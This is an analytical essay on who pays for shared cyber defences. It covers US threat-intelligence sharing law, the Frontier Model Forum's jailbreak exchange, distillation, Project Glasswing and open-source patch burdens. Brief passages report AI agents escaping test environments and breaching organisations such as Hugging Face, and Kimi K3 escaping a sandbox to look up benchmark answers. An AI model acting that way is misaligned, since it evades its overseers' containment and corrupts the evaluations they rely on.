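Before 2015, a company might have feared that sharing would break the law or expose it to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorised companies to share indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, regardless of other laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists an antitrust exemption and liability protection for companies that share in good faith under the Act's rules. The Act requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to a threat. *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that sharing does not waive a company's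 legal privilege over a document. The Act also limits how regulators can use what they receive.

The Act's protections became law in December 2015, but two years later only two AIS participants were contributing, so fear of legal trouble was probably not the main obstacle. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an article from the law firm Wiley, suggests that companies still worry about liability and that the Act covers too narrow a range of information. It also mentions low-value data and how little agencies share in return. Wider protection might help with the first two problems, but it would not improve the data or make agencies share more.

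The Act's expiry on 30 September 2025 was a rough test of how much its protections matter. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Later extensions moved the date to 30 September 2026 and then to 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned that losing the protections raised legal risk, particularly for sharing between private companies.

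Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he has not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal of the Act, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. This is one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the Act. Still, it suggests that legal protection matters more to a company deciding whether to start sharing than to one that already does.

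As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on the 11th. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want Congress to extend it for ten years through the annual defence bill. The extension is in the House version of that bill but not the Senate version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only with new limits on government pressure over online speech.

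### Rules that could make firms share

If members receive information only when they contribute, the second row of the earlier table changes. A firm that shares nothing would receive nothing and have to spend 12, so it would rather share and spend 8. But the US government cannot use this rule in AIS. According to the text on govinfo, nothing in the Act permits a federal agency to make sharing conditional on a company's own contributions. AIS therefore lacks the usual way to discourage free riders, even though the law was meant to encourage sharing. The restriction applies to federal agencies, so a private alliance can still set such a condition.

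A contribution rule also needs a check on quality. Members could meet a quota by sending thousands of stale addresses and withholding the useful ones, which would make the feed harder to use. Gordon and colleagues warn that badly designed incentives can backfire, and call for closer auditing of what members report.

Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for its partner's actual breach losses and paying it a fixed sum equal to the losses the partner would expect under the best plan. A firm that withholds a useful warning then bears the cost of the breach it could have prevented. If both firms follow the plan, the charges and payments cancel out on average. Gordon and colleagues did not test the scheme, which would require the organisation running it to verify every loss and know how likely each firm was to suffer a breach. Firms that hide breaches to protect their reputations would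 be reluctant to supply this information.

AIS uses tiered access, with one collection for federal agencies, one for all participants and one for companies that sign a closer collaboration agreement. In 2018 federal agencies received about 4 million indicators, while private companies received about 408,000. Agencies therefore share some indicators only with one another. This doesn't show that the tiers increased sharing, since the agencies might have exchanged the same information privately. The number of indicators in the collaboration tier fell from about 13,800 in 2023 to 6,151 in 2024. Some participants want a tier for their own industry, which AIS does not offer.

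AIS also conceals who supplied an indicator, which should help companies that fear embarrassment. Yet private participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. Either reputation was not the main obstacle or companies doubted that CISA could keep their names secret. Anonymity also prevents recipients from using a contributor's record to judge whether an indicator is reliable. In 2022 CISA began adding its own score to each indicator so that recipients could filter out doubtful ones. Total participation kept falling the next year, though it might have fallen further without the scores.

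### What changes when agents do the sharing

AI agents could remove some of these obstacles. With little effort, an agent can convert file formats, strip out personal details and add the background that AIS participants found missing. If firms withhold information mainly because preparing it takes too long, their agents should share much more than their staff did.

The incentive in Gordon and colleagues' model would remain, and might grow stronger, because a partner's agent can cut its monitoring as soon as the first useful warning arrives. An experimenter could test whether agents anticipate this by making sharing free in every run and fixing the partner's monitoring in half of them. If an agent withholds information only when its partner can cut back, it is probably free riding in the way the model predicts. If it withholds information in both cases, it must have another reason, such as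 an instruction to protect its owner's secrets.

Distrust may also be harder to overcome. An analyst who receives a doubtful indicator can set it aside, but an agent that blocks every address on a shared list could cut off its owner's customers because of one false report. An attacker who joined the exchange could submit such reports deliberately. Firms would then have good reason to ignore intelligence that a partner was willing to share.

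## Do rival AI developers pay for defences they all benefit from?

Since March 2025, the companies behind some of the most advanced AI models have privately shared threat intelligence through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and its members now also include Amazon and Meta. The six companies compete for customers but face many of the same attackers, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's.

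### What the six companies share

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six signed the agreement, which covers three classes of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, along with the people and methods behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

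Only members take part in the exchange, so it is a club good, and because sharing is voluntary, members can receive it without contributing. A company must show "clear intentions to contribute" to join the Forum, but the membership criteria set no minimum contribution.

Some of this information is riskier to share than the rest. Rivals learn almost nothing about a company when it reports an attacker's internet address. But reporting a jailbreak exposes a weakness in its product, and a report of a dangerous capability may show how far its unreleased models have advanced. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage. The agreement therefore lets recipients use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes,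 such as improving safeguards or testing models. This should reassure a company that wants to warn its rivals, although the company cannot easily check what their engineers do with the warning.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, and gave security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. None of these is a capability of concern, which is probably the kind of information members have most to lose by sharing, but a few examples are weak evidence of what members hold back. The Forum has also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work.

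The Forum plans to try sharing warnings with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI. More companies would then get the warnings, but each would have a little less reason to supply them, because others might supply them instead.

### Who contributes how much?

The Frontier Model Forum does not publish what each member contributes. Members' fees fund its operations, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the 2025 revenue all came from six equal fees, each company would have paid $500,000, a very small sum for companies of this size. But members' main contribution to an exchange like this is probably staff time and information, neither of which appears in the accounts.

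The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund for independent research. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropists, but the Forum does not say how much each gave. It does not list Amazon or Meta as funders. That alone does not make them free riders, since they may have contributed more in other ways.

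Without a breakdown by member, outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or whether the exchange depends on one of them, as the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing depended on one contributor in 2024. They also cannot tell whether the companies spend more on common defences than they would without the Forum. Members presumably know who sends what, so they may be able to pressure a company that only receives. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but does not say how many.

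Even a count of reports per member would not show who is free riding. A company with more users sees more attacks, so the group does best if that company reports more. A more useful measure is how much each report helps the other five members, which is unusually easy to estimate for jailbreaks. The Forum could test each shared jailbreak on all six companies' models and count how many it works on. It could then publish each member's total without naming the company or describing the jailbreaks. With only six members, however, outsiders might guess which total belonged to which company.

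### Joint action against distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers do this with their own models, for instance to make smaller and cheaper versions, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

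Suppose three developers have equally good models, and a cheap copy of any of them would cost each developer 30 in lost sales. Blocking the copying on one's own service costs 10. A developer that does this alone gains nothing, because the copier moves to another developer's service and the cheap copy still appears. If all three do it, each spends 10 to avoid losing 30. This is a weakest-link defence with two Nash equilibria, one in which all three block the copying and one in which none does. A developer that has found a good way to detect copying therefore has a selfish reason to share it with its two rivals.

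The incentive is weaker if the models differ. A developer loses less when someone copies a rival's special strength, and it may even benefit if the copy takes customers mainly from that rival. The example also assumes that the copier has no other model to copy. If a company outside the Forum had a strong model, the copier could use that instead, which is a good reason to extend the exchange to non-members.

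The defence produces several kinds of benefit at once:

| Part of the defence | Who benefits | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a developer's own sales | That developer | Private |
| Passing on signs of copying | Members of the exchange | Club |
| Keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers | Everyone | Public |

The argument that the public benefits from preventing distillation depends on copies lacking safeguards. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) adds that once a developer openly releases such a copy, attackers can use it without those safeguards. This is a strong argument against copying dangerous abilities, but a much weaker one against copying a model's skill at writing marketing emails. The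 public also loses something when the defence works, because many of the Chinese models in question are cheap or free.

Meserole accepts that distillation has many legitimate uses, but objects to industrial-scale copying that breaches a provider's terms. Even a perfect joint defence against such copying would do little to protect the American companies' lead if their rivals make most of their progress through their own research.

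The joint-product model of alliances predicts that members will contribute more readily when they keep a larger share of the benefit. The action against distillation fits this prediction, since it protects the companies' own sales. The evidence would be stronger if the companies published how much they spend on it compared with, say, sharing information about jailbreaks that help criminals but don't lose any developer customers.

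### Could a joint defence become a cartel?

American antitrust law makes companies cautious about sharing information with competitors. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, notes that the agencies made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. To catch a distiller, developers may need to compare customers' accounts and how heavily each customer uses their models, which comes close to that exception. The brief calls for new guidance from both agencies and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 that explicitly covers AI firms.

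Madhavi Singh, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues, by contrast, that such coalitions need more scrutiny. She focuses on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to a model for finding software flaws. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Singh notes that exchanging information can violate it even without price fixing. She also worries that members can secure their products before outsiders can, and that their shared practices may become industry standards that keep new companies out.

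This second worry applies less to the Forum, which exchanges warnings and does not give members a superior product. But if three developers trying to prevent distillation share a list of suspicious accounts and all block them, a start-up that one of them wrongly suspects could lose access to three of the best models at once. Agreeing to turn a customer away together might also be unlawful, even though each company could usually do so lawfully on its own. The developers could reduce these risks by sharing only the evidence, letting each company decide for itself, and giving customers a way to appeal.

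The threat of exclusion is a coalition's best way to get members to contribute, but a coalition that picks its members freely can also use exclusion against competitors. It can largely avoid this problem by admitting any developer that meets published conditions, including that it contribute. A small developer may have little to report, so the conditions should let it pay a fee or test other members' fixes instead.

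Singh proposes that the companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several to medical suppliers that wanted to work together. Such a letter could limit what members share and for how long. It makes a later lawsuit much less likely but does not rule one out. Meserole also asks for clearer guidance on what antitrust law permits, so the Forum and one of the critics of such coalitions want much the same thing from the government, though for opposite reasons.

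### A letter without a budget

In an open letter on 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, predicted that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread within months. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later put the number of signatories at about 150. The full text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, divides the work of cyber defence among four groups.

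| Group | What the signatories ask of it |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Fix its most dangerous weaknesses and demand more secure software |
| Security and technology companies | Make AI defences usable for hospitals, utilities and similar operators, and share threat intelligence |
| Governments | Pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, and coordinate the response to attacks |
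| Developers of advanced AI | Provide access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support |

Sabin (2026) reported for Axios, in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, that the letter's signatories made no specific investments and set no deadlines. NATO's spending target is hard to enforce, but it has a percentage and a year, so anyone can see which allies miss it. The letter's phrase "significant funding" is too vague to show whether a signatory has fallen short.

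An appeal that sets out no costs can still help with weakest-link tasks, where members may hold back only because they fear that others will. A company willing to patch its systems if its suppliers do may be somewhat reassured by seeing their names on the letter. A signature does very little to secure research, free tools or help for a poor hospital, because a signatory gains by leaving that work to others.

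In the letter, the AI developers name themselves among those who should pay, which is evidence against burden shifting. But some of them also add to the threat, which NATO's members do not usually do. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) notes that the appeal followed incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and breached several organisations. In one of them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer that makes attacks cheaper and then asks hospitals to spend more on defence shifts a cost onto them, unless it pays for at least part of the extra work.

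Some signatories linked the appeal to products they already sell. 1Password, for example, promoted its tools for giving AI agents access to systems without exposing passwords, according to TechInformed. This is legitimate, and the market will supply profitable defences without a letter. But those defences will reach the customers who can pay, while the signatories are mainly concerned about those with limited budgets.

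The letter asks security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. If each signatory published those figures every year, along with what it spent, readers could tell which of them had acted.

### Moonshot gives up some capability

Two months later, the Beijing developer Moonshot AI made a measurable sacrifice as it prepared to release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice environments but kept its general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

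A developer of open-weight models has few other ways to limit misuse, because it cannot close a user's account or update a model someone has already downloaded. Refusals had not worked well. When British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

Moonshot also tested a similar version without the cuts, using tasks that involve finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

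| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts lowered Kimi's hacking score by 9.5 percentage points, but lowered the best score among these open models by only 4.8. An attacker can choose whichever open model is best at hacking. That would have been Kimi at 90.5% without the cuts, but it is now DeepSeek's model at 85.7%. The other 4.7 points protect nobody unless DeepSeek makes a similar cut. Restraint among open-weight developers is thus another weakest-link defence, in which the least cautious developer sets the level of protection. The calculation assumes that attackers care only about this score, and that nobody retrains Kimi to restore what Moonshot removed.

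It is harder to say how much Moonshot lost by this decision. The released model scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so it kept most of what Moonshot's customers pay for. It probably became less appealing to people who test systems for flaws, and Moonshot also had to train a second version to measure the difference. Some of the loss falls on defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at finding them for the software's owner.

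Moonshot also had private reasons to be careful. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot therefore stood to gain by appearing responsible. That makes its decision less of a sacrifice, but the joint-product model suggests that such private benefits also give reason to hope for more decisions like it. When governments and customers reward restraint, developers get a private benefit from providing a public good.

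Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, though it helps only if they use that time. The developer loses sales and attention for a while, whereas removing training data weakens the model permanently unless someone retrains it.

### Should government run a shared threat centre?

The Forum's members can warn one another about what happens on their own services, but they know little about what hostile states are planning. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and industry would combine what they know. She thinks the need will be greatest in biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have channels for discussing them. But biological attacks are rare, much of the evidence is classified, and government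 and AI developers have no established channel between them.

Hersman's main example is a dispute in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. The government allowed them back at the end of the month. Hersman blames the dispute on a lack of shared facts and standard procedures. She concedes that it left little trust between the two sides, which makes a joint centre harder to build.

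In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an information-sharing centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre still had no timeline by February 2026, according to the brief from FDD, which wants the government to speed it up. Singh likes the proposal because companies that could share information under official supervision would have less need of private coalitions.

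Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's own and those between individual developers and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argues that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting a new institution. As the Forum's director he has an interest in that conclusion, but the slow progress of the government's proposal and the poor record of Automated Indicator Sharing both support his argument. But researchers know about that record only because an inspector general published it. The Forum has released no comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether a private exchange does better.

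A developer also has to consider how the government might respond to a warning. If reporting a jailbreak could lead to the forced withdrawal of its model, a company that expects to lose millions in sales has a strong reason not to report it, even when the report would protect its rivals. The Forum makes a similar point about sharing that triggers legal reporting duties. A threat centre would need a firm rule that officials cannot use voluntary reports to restrict the company that made them. The rule would need an exception for imminent danger, but a narrow one, because a broad exception would make companies afraid to report again.

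There is a stronger case for the government supplying intelligence than for it running the exchange. Only the government can tell a developer that a foreign weapons programme is trying to use its model. If some of the companies' staff had security clearances, it could do so through the Forum or the channels Meserole describes. Intelligence shared this way would not necessarily be useful, as CISA found with its classified indicators. But warnings about a few dangerous users might be more useful than lists of internet addresses, and a trial with one or two developers would test this before anyone builds a centre.

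### From developers to their agents

If several of the five firms on the shared network use agents built on the same company's model, one jailbreak could disable all of those agents. The developer can protect every firm that uses the model by repairing it once, so the repair is a best-shot task and the developer is the obvious one to do it. If the developer neglects the repair, the firms cannot compensate by watching longer. But they could agree to use models from different developers, so that a single jailbreak does not disable all the agents keeping watch.

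Agents might also make it safer for rival developers to share information. If one company shared a jailbreak with another, the recipient's agent could test it on the recipient's model, report whether it worked and help repair the flaw without showing the details to any employee. The company that shared the jailbreak would have less reason to fear that its competitor would use the information commercially. Both companies would still have to trust the agent, and each would want to inspect any agent the other had built.

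## Who pays to fix the flaws that AI finds?

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to find and fix security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software projects (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They and more than 40 other organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because attackers could have used it to find and exploit flaws. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

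### Credits and cash

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which let participants run Mythos Preview without paying. It also donated $4 million in cash, of which $2.5 million went to two open-source security programmes through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

A dollar of credit probably costs Anthropic less than a dollar, because it pays only for the computing, and the $100 million is a maximum. Credits also introduce organisations to a product they may later buy. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. As with Moonshot's restraint, such private benefits may encourage more gifts. But credits don't give volunteers an income. By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects. If the foundations had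 spent all $4 million on those reports, they would have had about $790 for each.

### From suspected flaws to patches

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers the company's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model suspected a flaw | 23,019 |
| The model rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
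| Security firms or Anthropic assessed it | 1,752 |
| They found it valid | 1,587 |
| They agreed it was high or critical | 1,094 |

About 91% of the assessed flaws were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had disclosed about 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Nobody had checked some of the 530, because some maintainers asked for reports straight away. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws of this severity.

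Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and its policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. Maintainers also already had too much to do. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to disclose flaws more slowly so they had time to design fixes.

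Later figures help show how much the first reason explains. They come from a public dashboard that counts flaws of every severity, so the 75 patches out of 530 are the wrong baseline for them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the comparable numbers for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
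| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch. The true figure may be somewhat lower because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. The count of patches may also miss unannounced fixes. But recent reporting can no longer be the main reason that flaws from May remain unpatched.

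Some flaws also wait in a queue before they are reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this check. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings, nearly two-thirds of all those it reported, without the firms' independent check. Some maintainers had asked for this, but it leaves them to check the findings themselves.

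### The work that reaches maintainers

Many maintainers are volunteers. A popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), but by March 2026 some projects were getting hundreds at once. Many early AI-written reports were nonsense. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, stopped paying rewards for reports after receiving too many that described nonexistent functions and crashes.

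Security reports improved as AI models did, but handling them did not become less work. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, writes that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. If each takes a working day, the workload grew from less than half of a full-time job to more than three. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. The reports also rarely include a fix.

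GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the problem as an "imbalance of benefit", in which the contributor may get the credit while the maintainer does the extra work. A Linux Foundation survey, covered in Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), found that the burden is heaviest on the largest projects. Maintainers of those projects rank burnout as their top concern.

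Duplicate reports make this worse. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Finding a flaw is a best-shot task, so a second report adds little, but a maintainer still has to read it to know it is a duplicate.

Suppose the five firms on the shared network all use one free software library, and their agents all find the same flaw in it. A proper repair takes 10 hours and is worth 6 hours of work to each firm. The repair would be worth 30 hours to the firms in total, but no firm will spend 10 hours to gain 6. Reporting the flaw takes almost no time, so the maintainer gets five reports and no repair. The firms would do better to have one agent report the flaw and to split the repair work, at 2 hours each.

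Flaws can go unfixed because organizations lack the ability to repair them, as well as because they are unwilling to pay. A security chief at the software company Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. Those banks might pay for a repair if somebody offered one.

### When companies fix their own code

In May, Anthropic reported that business customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. A company also keeps more of the benefit when it repairs its own product than when it repairs open-source code that others use.

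But the two numbers are hard to compare because Anthropic does not say how many flaws the businesses found or how serious they were. Mozilla is a more useful example, since its Firefox browser is open source but has paid developers. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. This suggests that having paid staff who know the code matters more than whether the code is open.

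Paid staff can still struggle to sort the findings. Cloudflare's security chief told CyberScoop that AI scanners had made this harder, partly because scanners asked to find flaws tend to report them, even speculative ones. Yet Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and judged its false-alarm rate better than human testers'. The amount of extra work therefore depends a good deal on which model people use.

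### Would attackers have found the flaws anyway?

Rusackas, in *Project Glasswing and the ASF*, accepts that maintainers who already work nights and weekends without pay will receive a large number of findings they did not request. He replies that AI can find flaws whether or not open-source projects take part. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

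The duplicates in Torvalds's inbox support this reply. If researchers with the same tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers with those tools can probably find them too. Delay is also becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to release a fix.

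This is a good reason to look for flaws, but it doesn't settle who should pay to repair them or show that faster disclosure is always better. If a project can repair ten flaws a month, sending it forty reports instead of ten produces no extra repairs. The additional reports help only if they include something more urgent than the first ten, and the maintainer has to read them all to find out. A maintainer who asks for slower disclosure may be using limited time sensibly. The finder can help by reporting the most serious flaws first, and by paying for more repairs if it wants to send reports faster.

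### Help with checking and writing patches

Anthropic pays six security firms to do some of the checking. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, which received some of its donations, to help maintainers sort reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. These arrangements move much of the cost of checking back to the organisations doing the searching.

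Poireault counts at least five industry efforts to help with repairs, launched between May and July 2026. The White House also announced Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting and patching of flaws. Even without writing any fixes, a shared reporting centre could save maintainers work by removing duplicate reports. Project Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, is backed by $5 billion but concentrates on Red Hat's business customers. Its fixes will be a club good, protecting only customers, unless the companies also give them to the original projects.

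AI can write both reports and patches. In *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026), Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, says the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, at first a sceptic, found some of the patches "pretty good". 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a larger test, which analysed 6,080 patches that two AI models wrote for six recently disclosed flaws.

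| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else important | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but also changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The success rate rose only to 31% when the models had carefully checked information about the flaw and its fix, and fell to 15% when that information was wrong. Each attempt cost $2 to $3, so at the average success rate a good patch would cost around $10 to generate. Someone would still have to work out which of about four patches was the good one.

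1Password chose flaws with complicated fixes, so its results do not represent ordinary bugs. After publication, critics objected that its settings may have limited what the models could do. Anthropic responded that the answer is to check patches by running the software and to leave the final decision to human experts. 1Password tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anthropic had moved on to Opus 5.5 by October, and newer models may well do better.

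Even perfect patches would leave Stenberg with most of his work. He says that a flaw is usually quick to fix once he has confirmed it, and that AI is still weak at judging whether a bug is a security problem. Help with that judgement would save projects like curl more time than help with writing code, although a tested patch would be more valuable to projects where designing the fix takes longest.

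### When hurried patches cause outages

A patch protects people only after they install it, and installing it quickly has risks. After AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, authorities urged organisations to update. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that updating caused some limited outages and delays.

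The clearest evidence linking the PHP patching to a major outage in November 2026 concerns the US National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems failed to restart after the patching, including at the NSA. The agency said only that its network went down during routine maintenance. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that banking and NSA sources also told Congress that defensive updates had triggered outages. This evidence about the banks is weaker because it is second-hand and the sources are unnamed. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

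This account excludes other failures that month. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, which it traced partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. It did not say what the fix was for. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected.

Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Suppose a bank that spends two weeks testing a patch runs a 4% risk of a breach that would cost it 100, while installing the patch immediately brings a 10% risk of an outage that would cost it 20. The bank's expected loss is 4 if it tests and 2 if it doesn't, so it skips testing. But if the outage would also cost its customers 30, the total expected loss from skipping testing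 rises to 5, which makes testing better overall. A breach would often harm customers too, however, and that could make immediate installation better again. Faster testing would reduce the risk of both breaches and outages.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

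Here too, a few parties found the weaknesses and many more have to adapt. This time a replacement already exists, because the weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Organisations still have to replace the old methods in their own systems. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia, together with eight technology companies, have urged them to do so faster.

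Some of the cost may be hard to avoid. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that organisations may be unable to secure some equipment they buy today. The agency also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Switching to quantum-resistant encryption later will not protect messages that adversaries have already stored and may one day be able to read.

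Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Their statement includes no funding for others to switch. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives the second claim some support, although they did not say whether they had found the same ones.

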